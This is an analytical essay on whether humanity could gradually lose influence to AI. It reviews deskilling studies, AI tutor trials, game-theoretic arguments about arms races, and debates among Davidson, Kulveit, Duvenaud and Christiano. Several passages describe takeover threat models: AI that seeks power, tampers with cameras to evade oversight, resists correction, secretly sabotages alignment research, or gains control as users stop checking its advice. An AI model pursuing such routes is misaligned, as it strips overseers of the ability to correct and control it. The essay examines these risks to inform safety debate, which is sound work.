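This evidence gives some support to both sides of the argument about culture. People who regret a message can learn from it, as Davidson would expect, but those who don't realise they believe something false have nothing to learn from, which is closer to what Sahoo describes. The evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

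Developers use ratings like these to train AI, so users' approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program developers use to guide training by predicting which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick among the answers. Its picks were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so that particular model wasn't favoring answers that take over people's decisions, or doing much to filter them out.

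### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

People can keep their values and still lose the ability to act on them. The best-known evidence on AI and skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a review of 20 trials, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

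Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the clinics switched AI on or off according to the date. The study covered 795 examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The share of these examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

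The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points, and AI may not have caused all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the effect, but other differences might have mattered. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. To suggest a possible mechanism, Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI to help.

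A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

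| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was taken away, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors ended with a lower detection rate, five with a higher one and two with about the same rate.

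The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss might fade once people give AI up. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial could also have missed a small effect, because some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

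AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and describes it as an early signal, which seems about right.

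### Two trials of AI tutors

Skills also disappear if the next generation never acquires them. In 2026, two randomised trials of AI tutors in schools reported very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested a version of Gemini that guides students through problems, in a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in the classes with Gemini were asked to use it in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which suggests that students there usually gain little in a year. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its plan in advance. With only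 48 classes, the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy's online lessons and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answer. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. Students seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it in depth. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

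The Tennessee students were in remedial sessions and used a different tutor, so these results don't show that AI tutors work in Africa but not in America. How students use the tutor probably matters a great deal. In Sierra Leone, teachers built it into their lessons, and Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that in over 90% of conversations students were trying to understand something rather than just asking for the answer. Schools can arrange for students to use AI this way, but an adult with a form due by five o'clock will usually just want the answer.

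### When reliance is harmless

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigators who use GPS and can no longer find their way by the stars. These navigators still decide where to go and know whether they have arrived.

People rely on calculators but can still catch errors. Someone who types in 48 × 52 and gets 24,960 can tell that something is wrong, because 50 × 50 is 2,500. They can then work out the answer on paper or borrow another calculator. Reliance becomes dangerous when people can no longer check a decision, or when they can see that it's wrong but reversing it would do too much harm.

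People can have a decision checked without being experts themselves. Few patients can judge a surgeon's work, but another surgeon can, and a hospital or a court can act on what that surgeon finds. This works as long as enough people learn surgery. If young doctors learned only to approve what AI recommended, patients could still ask for a second opinion, but it would come from another AI, which might make the same mistakes. If law firms stopped training beginners, anyone who wanted to challenge an AI's legal advice would have the same problem.

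The colonoscopy figures can illustrate how a decision to use AI could become harder to reverse. Suppose doctors at a hospital find adenomas in 28% of examinations, and AI raises this to 36%. Giving up the AI straight away would lower the detection rate by 8 points. If the doctors kept using it and their unaided rate fell to 22%, as it did in Poland, giving it up would lower the rate by 14 points. The hospital would then have a stronger reason to keep the AI, even though the AI had not improved. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different groups of doctors.

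Zhou's hospital at Stanford had a much easier choice. In a three-month trial, its doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and the unit stopped using the system. People can easily drop AI that doesn't help them, but the choice will be hard when it does help, at least if handing decisions to reliable AI is a loss.

### From individuals to a civilisation

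None of these studies measured whether humanity is losing influence. They followed individuals for a week, a few months or at most a few years. Many people can also lack a skill without much harm to society, as long as others have it. Most people can't fly a plane or read a company's accounts, but pilots and auditors can.

Low rates of harm in individual conversations aren't very reassuring either, because the effect on society depends on whether the errors are biased in the same direction. Suppose AI advice changes the vote of one person in 1,000 in a city with a million voters. If the changes are random, they nearly cancel out and one side typically gains about 30 votes, but if they all favour the same side, it gains 1,000. Millions of people now take advice from a handful of models, so even a slight shared bias could affect society more than a few thousand cases of dramatic delusion.

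Sharma and colleagues suggest that such effects might spread through competition, because people will have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI agents. Suppose two charities campaign against homelessness. One lets AI choose its message and raises twice as much money, although the message isn't quite what its staff believe. The other will be tempted to do the same. After a while, much of what charities tell the public could reflect AI's priorities more than their staff's. This is a plausible link between personal habits and the wider culture, but the study didn't test it.

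Sharma and colleagues also point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. Someone might have accurate beliefs, firm values and an honest AI assistant, and still have no influence because her work, money and vote no longer count for much. So even if every conversation with Claude were harmless, most of the argument about work and government would still hold.

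Testing whole institutions would be more informative. A tax office or hospital could switch off its AI for a week each year and record which jobs its staff could still do, how many mistakes they made and how long they took. If the results got worse each year, the staff would be losing their ability to take over from the AI. The Norwegian trial did something like this with 13 doctors, and they could still do the job.

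## Would AI that does what it is told prevent this?

Almost no step in the argument so far requires AI to disobey. The supermarket's ordering software, the pension fund's manager and the government's adviser could all follow instructions faithfully while people lost influence. Davidson thinks this is the argument's weakest point, because if AI did what people wanted, they could ask it whether they were losing control, and it would tell them the truth and help them stop the loss.

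### Davidson's dilemma

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if AI is badly misaligned, the main danger is that it will seek power and take over. If it is well aligned, leaders will have truthful and extremely capable advisers, who will warn them and help them reach agreements with their rivals. Humans would still hold power, though those leaders might end up with nearly all of it.

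A case between these is AI that doesn't seek power but keeps falling somewhat short of what people want. An AI financial adviser, for example, might never steal from its clients but play down distant risks because they prefer cheerful reports. Davidson accepts that AI like this could gradually disempower everyone, but he doubts that AI would stay like this for long. Developers would set millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. At that speed, a million of them would do 100 million years' worth of human thinking in a year. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. AIs that secretly sabotaged the work would be seeking power, so they wouldn't belong to this middle case.

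He also considers AIs that care only about getting a good score on each task. They would make little progress on alignment, but once they had their score, they wouldn't bother to hide this, so he expects people to notice. People might then fix the problem or accidentally create an AI that does seek power.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives this some support with a mathematical model. In the model, aligned behaviour puts a family of AI copies at a disadvantage in ordinary times but helps it survive shocks. If each copy chooses independently, the family can keep a mix of aligned and self-directed members, as an investor holds both shares and cash. If all the copies act alike, the family can't hedge and ends up entirely aligned or entirely self-directed. Copies of one AI model do tend to behave alike. But the mathematical model is about a mixture of good and bad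 behaviour, which isn't quite the same as AI that is always slightly misaligned.

Davidson's reasoning depends on alignment research getting results if enough AIs work on it. He admits that the problem might get harder as AIs become more intelligent and do more complicated things. Christiano is also unsure. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves. That hope is a weak reason to rule out the middle case.

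Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and isn't egregiously bad at resolving conflicts between those wishes. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI, but agrees that it couldn't if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson answers that even if AI met only the lower standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking.

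### Two countries with loyal advisers

Duvenaud accepts that AI loyal to its users might be enough to prevent disempowerment. But he doubts that it would solve collective-action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat, and asks whether the diplomats could stop the race.

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their army or hand it to AI, which reacts faster. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

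| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hands over to AI** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B keeps people in charge, country A gets a payoff of 4 by handing control to AI and 3 by keeping people in charge. If B hands over control, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping people in charge. A's loyal AI adviser will therefore recommend handing over control whatever B does, and B's adviser will recommend the same to B. If both countries follow this advice, each gets 1 when it could have had 3, even though neither adviser has lied or disobeyed.

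Davidson's answer is that the leading countries and companies are few and deal with each other again and again. Suppose A and B face this choice every year, and each will hold back until the other hands over, then hand over for good. Let d be how much a leader values next year compared with this year. Holding back is worth 3 every year. Handing over is worth 4 once and 1 every year after that, so holding back is better when

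3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d / (1 − d)

which is true if d is at least one third. Most leaders are probably that patient.

Repetition helps much less if one surprise move can win the race permanently. Suppose handing over first gives A some chance of getting 4 every year from then on, and otherwise 1. If that chance is at least two thirds, A can expect an average of at least 3 a year in future, plus the extra gain in the first year, so it won't hold back however patient it is. Military AI that improved very quickly could create this situation.

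Verification can help even if the countries face the choice only once. Suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching a secret handover in time for the other side to respond. A cheater who is caught gets 1 instead of 4, so on average cheating is worth 4 − 3p. If p is above one third, cheating is worth less than the 3 that A gets from an honest agreement.

Software is much harder to inspect than missile silos. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of coordination failures, lists this and the lack of any global authority as the main obstacles to agreement on AI. Davidson describes a further difficulty while arguing against his own view. To check that B's AI will keep a promise, A's AI might have to examine all of that system's code and training data. B won't allow that, because A's AI could pass on what it learned, and nobody has verified A's AI either.

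Better advice can also change the outcome if leaders have misjudged what they stand to gain. Suppose an honest adviser tells A that its leaders would soon lose control of the army after a handover, so handing over alone is really worth 2. Holding back is then A's best choice if B also holds back. Each country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. This leaves a problem of assurance, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests may be the right description of the AI race. Bank runs are similar, in that people take their money out because they expect others to. Deposit insurance stops bank runs by removing the reason for fear, but nobody offers countries that kind of insurance.

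Very capable diplomats might also create new obstacles. Duvenaud worries that they would race to commit themselves first. Suppose a deal would give two countries combined gains worth 100, and each diplomat proves that it can't accept less than 60. No deal is then possible, even if both countries would have been happy with 50. Weaker countries might also refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it would disempower them later. Duvenaud says he doesn't know whether collective-action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

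Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, and treats alignment as only the first of two phases. In the second, people would have to agree to limit how they use aligned AI. He thinks this would be much harder than agreeing to pause AI development, because nations, firms and individuals would all gain by using AI more than their rivals do.

The table supports Duvenaud's narrower point that loyalty isn't enough by itself. But Davidson relies on more than loyalty. A few patient leaders who could inspect each other's systems might well keep an agreement. The danger is greatest if a short lead can become permanent before rivals can check what the others are doing.

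### Loyal to whom?

AI that does what it is told must take its instructions from someone. Kulveit expects governments to build AI that serves the state rather than whoever is in office. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), he argues that even if everyone had a personal AI that was completely loyal to them, companies and states could afford much better ones.

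For illustration, Kulveit supposes that individuals now have 60% of the world's ability to pursue goals, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI made individuals 10 times as capable and companies and states 100 times as capable (these multipliers are also invented), individuals' share would fall to 13%. Every individual would have gained a loyal and useful assistant, but individuals as a group would have lost most of their relative influence.

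Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to the best one a company can buy, though he admits that there is no good theory of how AIs of unequal ability would bargain. Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but a clever opponent can sometimes outwit a human lawyer. Companies would also gain more than individuals from switching to AI, because their knowledge is now scattered among employees who forget things and misunderstand each other, while a company's AIs could share everything. Even if the law guaranteed everyone equally good AI, millions of personal AIs with different goals would struggle to act together.

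Kulveit concludes that personal AIs would help a little, but people would also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One reader of his post suggests that the government give every citizen an equally capable AI and let these AIs debate in an enormous parliament. That would reduce the inequality, but people would have to rely on the government to set up the system fairly and keep it going after the government no longer needed them.

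Another reader asks why companies would do things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. A company's AI might still be working for human owners when it defeats a customer's AI in court, so Kulveit's argument gives a stronger reason to think that most people would lose influence than that everyone would.

Duvenaud tries to cover the second case with a story about monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely take their side. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't make money as freely as people who work for themselves, so they gradually become few and weak. The city keeps taxing the forest or bidding for it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them. The story shows how loyal representatives could lose. But the monkeys never owned the city, whereas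 people now own nearly everything, and Davidson points out that no part of the human economy exists to serve monkeys.

### What leaders might give away

David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, suggested that powerful people might give their AI the long-term future in return for a century of wealth. He thinks leaders could make that bargain even if they saw the danger clearly. As more of them did, the rest would feel pressure to follow, since a leader who fell far behind in the short term would lose power anyway.

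Davidson replies that this scenario requires misaligned AI, because otherwise a leader could hand over control to an AI that still represented them. He imagines leaders sheltering in a bunker while their AIs compete, then coming out to control whatever those AIs have won. An AI can fight as ruthlessly for its owner as for itself, so loyalty might put it at very little disadvantage.

Krueger mainly worries that the safest AI would perform much worse than the alternatives. People might then know how to build aligned AI and still not use it, because their competitors don't. Duvenaud similarly thinks the outcome depends on how much people would have to give up to avoid a race. If it is a lot, he says, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

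It also matters whether people fall behind once or keep falling further behind. Suppose two equal companies compete, and only one of them insists on keeping its AI answerable to people. If this makes it 10% smaller just once, it will stay at 90% of its rival's size. If it falls 2% further behind every year, it will be at 36% after 50 years. In the dilemma, Davidson assumes something like the first case, in which AIs solve alignment so that it takes few resources. Krueger expects something closer to the second.

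Leaders might not listen to good advice either. Someone replying to Davidson asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. A president who wants to impose price controls can usually find an economist who approves, and could presumably find an AI that approves too. Davidson thinks there are limits to this, because companies need AI that tells the truth wherever they can check the results, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. He is less confident that AI would warn people about a future that was much worse than it could have been, as opposed to one in which everyone died.

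### Does the slow story end in force anyway?

People had a version of this argument in 2019, in the comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained that the story hid its violent ending, in which AI controls robot armies.

Christiano agreed that he had given the wrong impression of the ending. But he didn't expect robot armies to be an early problem in Part I, where companies and governments pursue whatever they can measure. He thought developers could probably stop AI from killing people, for example by training it to take actions whose results look acceptable on video. Shulman pointed out that, as Christiano had written, an AI could tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that a weaker AI would probably notice early signs of tampering, so this protection would fail only late in the process.

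He also admitted that Part I was misleading about time, because the slow loss of control might last only about a year before machines took over by force. He focused on that period because it was the last in which people could still have done something.

Shulman then gave an early version of Davidson's dilemma. "Intermediate scenarios are unstable," he wrote, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo earlier damage, such as the harm from social media designed to get clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything. But he could imagine a lasting split in which AI ruled the United States and China while people still governed Japan with the help of an obedient robot army.

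Other critics have argued that Part I, often known as "you get what you measure", is also a story about AI seeking power. An economy can depend on AI without disaster if people can still correct the AI's mistakes. YouTube, for instance, first recommended whatever people would click on, then changed the system to learn from human feedback. The critics say the loss of control would become permanent only if something prevented such repairs, and that an AI that resists correction is the only convincing candidate. Competition and confusion already make repairs difficult, but people still manage some.

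This is a serious objection, but YouTube needed its viewers, advertisers and staff when it made that change. If companies no longer needed people, they would have less reason to fix what people wanted fixed, even if no AI resisted. A reader of Davidson's post argues that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while people remain indispensable to the economy. Another adds that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population. So even if obsolescence would be harmless with perfectly aligned AI, it could make misaligned AI more dangerous.

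### How likely do people think it is?

In 2019, Christiano thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. But in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

Christiano has also put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his estimate rises to near 50% over three years if AI laboratories don't take steps to prevent it. According to Patel, Christiano also sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence that could overthrow the government will exist within a year. If a takeover that soon would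 require such an AI, the two one-year estimates imply roughly a 30% chance that it would take over once it existed.

If Christiano is right about the timing, a slow loss of influence may hardly have begun before something worse happens. But he defines takeover broadly, as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and even Donald Trump would be as helpless against them as an ordinary person against the US military. People could reach that situation by handing over power gradually. His estimate doesn't strictly exclude this, though the speed he expects fits a sudden takeover better.

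Estimates for gradual disempowerment are rarer and harder to compare. Davidson gives only a ratio, in which everyone losing power despite solved alignment is one-tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If those two each had a 20% chance, for example, the first would have a 2% chance. Krueger objects that gradual disempowerment doesn't have to be as likely as the other dangers to deserve attention, and few people would ignore a 2% chance of humanity permanently losing control. He adds that today's systems aren't aligned, so a threat that depends on misalignment isn't far-fetched.

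Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. His estimate isn't directly comparable to Davidson's ratio, because it also covers cases in which alignment isn't solved or someone stays in power. None of these numbers comes from a testable model, and they mostly show how much informed people disagree.

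### Is it a loss to hand decisions to trustworthy AI?

Davidson also questions whether losing control would be bad, which both sides have mostly assumed so far. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. It could also give people more effective control by getting them what they want when they would have failed on their own. Refusing to hand over decisions might then be a grave mistake. He expects that people will eventually see human decision-making as a risk, and he finds this reasonable, comparing it to "letting a 10 year old make big decisions."

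Parents make big decisions for a ten-year-old, but they expect the child to take over later. Some people who expect a good future with AI describe a more permanent arrangement, in which humans live like well-kept pets. A cat may have a very pleasant life, but it can't appeal to anyone if its owner gives it up to move to a flat that doesn't allow cats.

Whether that matters depends partly on whose interests the AI would consider. When someone suggested that people should widen their moral concern and gladly share the future with AIs, Duvenaud asked whether the AIs' moral concern would include us. He observed that whoever takes over is usually glad they did, so their approval is weak evidence that the takeover was good. He told 80,000 Hours that the resources that support one person might instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better, and that keeping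 a "legacy human" alive could then look irresponsible. An AI could reach this conclusion because it had generous values, and people who had permanently given up control couldn't overrule it.

A reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggests building AI that works as an extension of its user. The reader compares this to having artificial legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair, because with artificial legs you are still the one walking. AI that worked like this would avoid much of the problem, at least for the people who had it. But nobody yet knows how to build it reliably, and competition between its users could still lead them to disaster.

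It may also be hard to tell when someone has handed over a decision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. The AI gains power over events as its user stops questioning its advice, and its answers influence how soon that happens. A test at launch could therefore show that no single answer does much harm, but not show what happens after a thousand good answers have led the user to stop checking.

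The case for handing control to AI is strongest when people can reverse the decision. Suppose a future run by people is worth 50, one run by a trustworthy AI is worth 100, and one run by an untrustworthy AI is worth nothing. If people are 90% sure that their AI is trustworthy, handing over control permanently is worth 90 on average, so Davidson is right that refusing would mean giving up a lot. But if they could reclaim control whenever the AI turned out badly, handing it over would be worth 95, because the worst result would be 50 instead of nothing.

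Competition may make that safeguard hard to keep. Davidson notes that the firmest way for rival countries to bind themselves to an agreement might be to give AI full control of their armed forces. If either country could take back control at any time, the other would have less reason to trust the deal. The two countries in the table could then end their arms race only by deliberately and permanently giving up the control they had hoped to protect.

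## Would people notice in time and be able to turn back?

Two governments that permanently gave their armies to AI would at least know what they had done. Most of the handovers described so far are smaller, and people could undo any one of them with little trouble. Slowness also looks like a safeguard, because if control slips away over several decades, people have that long to object.

### The case for waiting

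Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a takeover or coup may become obvious only when it is too late to stop, and that powerful people or AIs will be working hard to make it succeed. A gradual loss of control would be easier to understand once it had begun, and people could use AI to help them respond, unless the AI was sabotaging them. Davidson therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until later. He adds that if everyone stood to lose everything, they would have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it.

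This may be sensible advice for researchers choosing what to work on this year, but it assumes that people will be at least as able to respond later as they are now. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay about how complex systems fail, gives examples of problems that weaken people's or systems' ability to respond to them. A criminal gang that bribes police and frightens witnesses becomes harder to prosecute, so it can bribe more police. HIV destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

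Such a spiral has a critical threshold, usually well before the end, after which the victim can't recover without outside help. Someone in a cult may be unable to leave once she has no money or friends outside it, even if nobody physically stops her. If humanity passed a threshold like this, it would have no outside help. A loss of control could take forty years, and the last realistic chance to reverse it could come in year fifteen.

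### When is a loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen while people were alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough by itself, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the rules it works under.

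By this standard, a labour share of 1% would be a serious loss of influence, but not a permanent one if voters could still tax the owners of the computers. None of the effects found in the studies of chatbots, colonoscopies or the job market is close to permanent either.

A working off switch for the AI that runs a country's hospitals wouldn't be a "realistic" way to turn back if using it would do immense harm, as shutting down the power grid would.

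### What turning back requires

People would first have to notice the problem. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow ones. Suppose a ministry has twenty analysts who study long-term risks. It moves them to deal with a wave of layoffs, then a banking scare, and the best ones leave because they never get to finish anything. After ten years, nobody at the ministry could describe a slow loss of control or predict one.

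They would also have to agree on what to do. People who had lost their jobs to AI would want something different from people living on AI shares. Arguing against his own view, Davidson points out that the people in charge would include hundreds of company executives, officials and owners. None of them would be about to die, so their selfish reasons to act might be weak. Some might refuse mutually beneficial deals because they thought the other side was wicked, which he compares to the conflict between Israel and Palestine.

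People who noticed the problem would also need the means to act, including workers who could still do the jobs AI had taken over. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because officers worried about attacks on GPS. This was easy because the textbooks and some of the teachers were still around. It would have been harder after fifty years, and harder still for something as complicated as running air traffic control or a tax office.

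Finally, people would have to accept the loss of what AI gave them, and the richer it had made them, the more they would lose. In the made-up economy of bread and wine, people would lose 73% of their meals by giving up 1,000 units of compute, and more than 99% by giving up 100,000 units.

People could regain control without abandoning AI, as long as they could change what it was doing. If the AI follows instructions, people might be able to redirect it with little effort or loss. Redirecting it would be hard or risky mainly if people no longer understood the system well enough to change it safely, or if a rival would take advantage of any change.

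### A loop through the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. If so, people who are losing influence in one of them can't count on the other two to rescue them. A made-up example shows how this might work:

1. Haulage companies replace 200,000 drivers with self-driving lorries. The drivers' union could once have emptied the supermarkets within days by calling a strike, but now it has hardly any members.
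2. The union used to pay for election campaigns and lobby the transport ministry. The ministry now hears mostly from the haulage companies and relies more on their taxes. At their request, it drops a rule that a human dispatcher must approve changes of route.
3. Few voters know anyone who works in transport any more. The news, much of it written by AI, describes human dispatchers as slow and dangerous, which may by then be true. Voters start to think of human approval as an old-fashioned risk.
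4. The government makes the same change for railways, ports and air traffic control, and voters accept it. The people who worked there lose their jobs, and their unions shrink too.

Each step might make transport cheaper and safer, and no AI has to want power for any of this to happen.

The strength of such loops is much less clear. Suppose people lose one unit of influence in the economy, and each of the loop's three links passes on 80% of the loss. After one round, a further loss of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51 units, comes back to the economy. Each later round adds less, and the total loss approaches 1 / (1 − 0.51), or about 2 units. But if each link passes on 110%, the loss that comes back is 1.33 units after one round and 4.2 after five, and it keeps growing.

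Nobody has measured these links. They plausibly exist, since companies already influence governments, but they may not be strong enough to make losses grow without limit. Even so, the weaker loop doubles the original loss.

### Could the same links help people?

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why the three areas, which start out good, wouldn't keep one another good. He argues that if people keep their wealth, they can use it to keep their influence over culture and the state.

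Something like this happened in Britain, where workers used each gain to win the next. In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns. It legalised trade unions in 1871, and the unions later helped to found the Labour Party. Members of parliament got a salary in 1911, which made it easier for workers to become politicians.

David Krueger agrees that the economy and culture are closely linked, but doesn't see why that would stop them from going wrong together. He worries most about the idea that it is good to hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. If that idea prevails, people may use their wealth and votes to speed up the handover.

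By the arithmetic above, a gain of one unit would grow just as a loss does. The links alone therefore can't settle the argument, because the result also depends on what starts the process and keeps pushing it. British workers had a strong push in their favour because factories and armies needed them. AI would weaken or reverse that push. But people start with nearly all the world's wealth and every vote, so they have a lot to push back with.

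Davidson accepts part of Krueger's point. He expects ordinary competition to make people more willing to hand decisions to AI, even if they haven't become poorer. He thinks this would be disastrous if the AI were sufficiently misaligned, but is unsure how much to worry if it never sought power.

People may also undo some of the damage. In the lorry example, voters might force the ministry to bring back human dispatchers on the busiest roads after the second step. In the stronger loop, 1.33 units of loss return after each round. If people undid a little over a quarter of that, less than one unit would return, and the losses would die out. But people may become less able to make such repairs as their influence shrinks. They would pass the critical threshold once they could no longer undo that quarter, even if they still had plenty of influence.

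### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks writers on gradual loss have mostly left out such repairs. He finds that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse, so in them society slides towards disaster while people watch. He blames this omission on technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

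Jedlička points out that people respond to what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will and withdraw their money. If voters blame AI for a wave of layoffs, politicians may have to act even if the real cause was bad management.

Such beliefs can turn into organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance today. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, protesters have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to spoil AI training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. But people whose jobs depend on AI would have reasons to defend it. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists"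 and "anti-AI radicals" forming hostile political blocs.

People's private experiences with AI could also divide them. In one experiment he describes, children bonded within days with a robot that couldn't speak, and turned to it for comfort when their mothers were away. Some people who grow up with AI like this may want to protect it. Others may feel that it is taking away their freedom and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance.

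He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. This makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely. Some countries might slow down, reverse course or go to war over AI.

Jedlička calls the most dramatic version of this a "social singularity". The older term "technological singularity" refers to the point at which AI transforms the world. A social singularity would happen when people's expectation of that point became strong enough to change the development of AI. It could come before the technological singularity and might even prevent it.

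He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. They mention it mainly to suggest that AI-assisted security forces would contain a revolution. But most of his examples show that people fight back, not that they win. The looms stayed in use after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

The Swing rioters did better, since threshing machines did not return on the old scale, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites. But farm labour was so cheap that many farmers lost little by doing without the machines. Resistance may be easiest when the machine's advantage is small, and AI's advantage would probably be large and growing.

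Jedlička uses the history of railway gauges to show how political decisions can steer a technology, but the same history also supports the other side. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 favoured the narrower of two competing track widths. The wider one had done better in speed trials, but much less of it had been laid. The narrow gauge's early lead had become too expensive to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues fear the same could happen with AI.

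Uneven adoption of AI would help people turn back only if the slower countries could stay slow. A country that kept people in charge could show others that this was possible and preserve skills they had lost. But if it fell too far behind, it might have to buy AI from the leading countries or do what they wanted.

Jedlička accepts several of these limits. He writes that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in charge and set a society's path permanently. Events might also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and even participants rarely see revolutions coming. If police and armies became automated during that time, a revolt would be less likely to succeed. His critique gives reason to think a smooth, peaceful loss of control is less likely, but people could also lose control permanently if they fought for it and lost.

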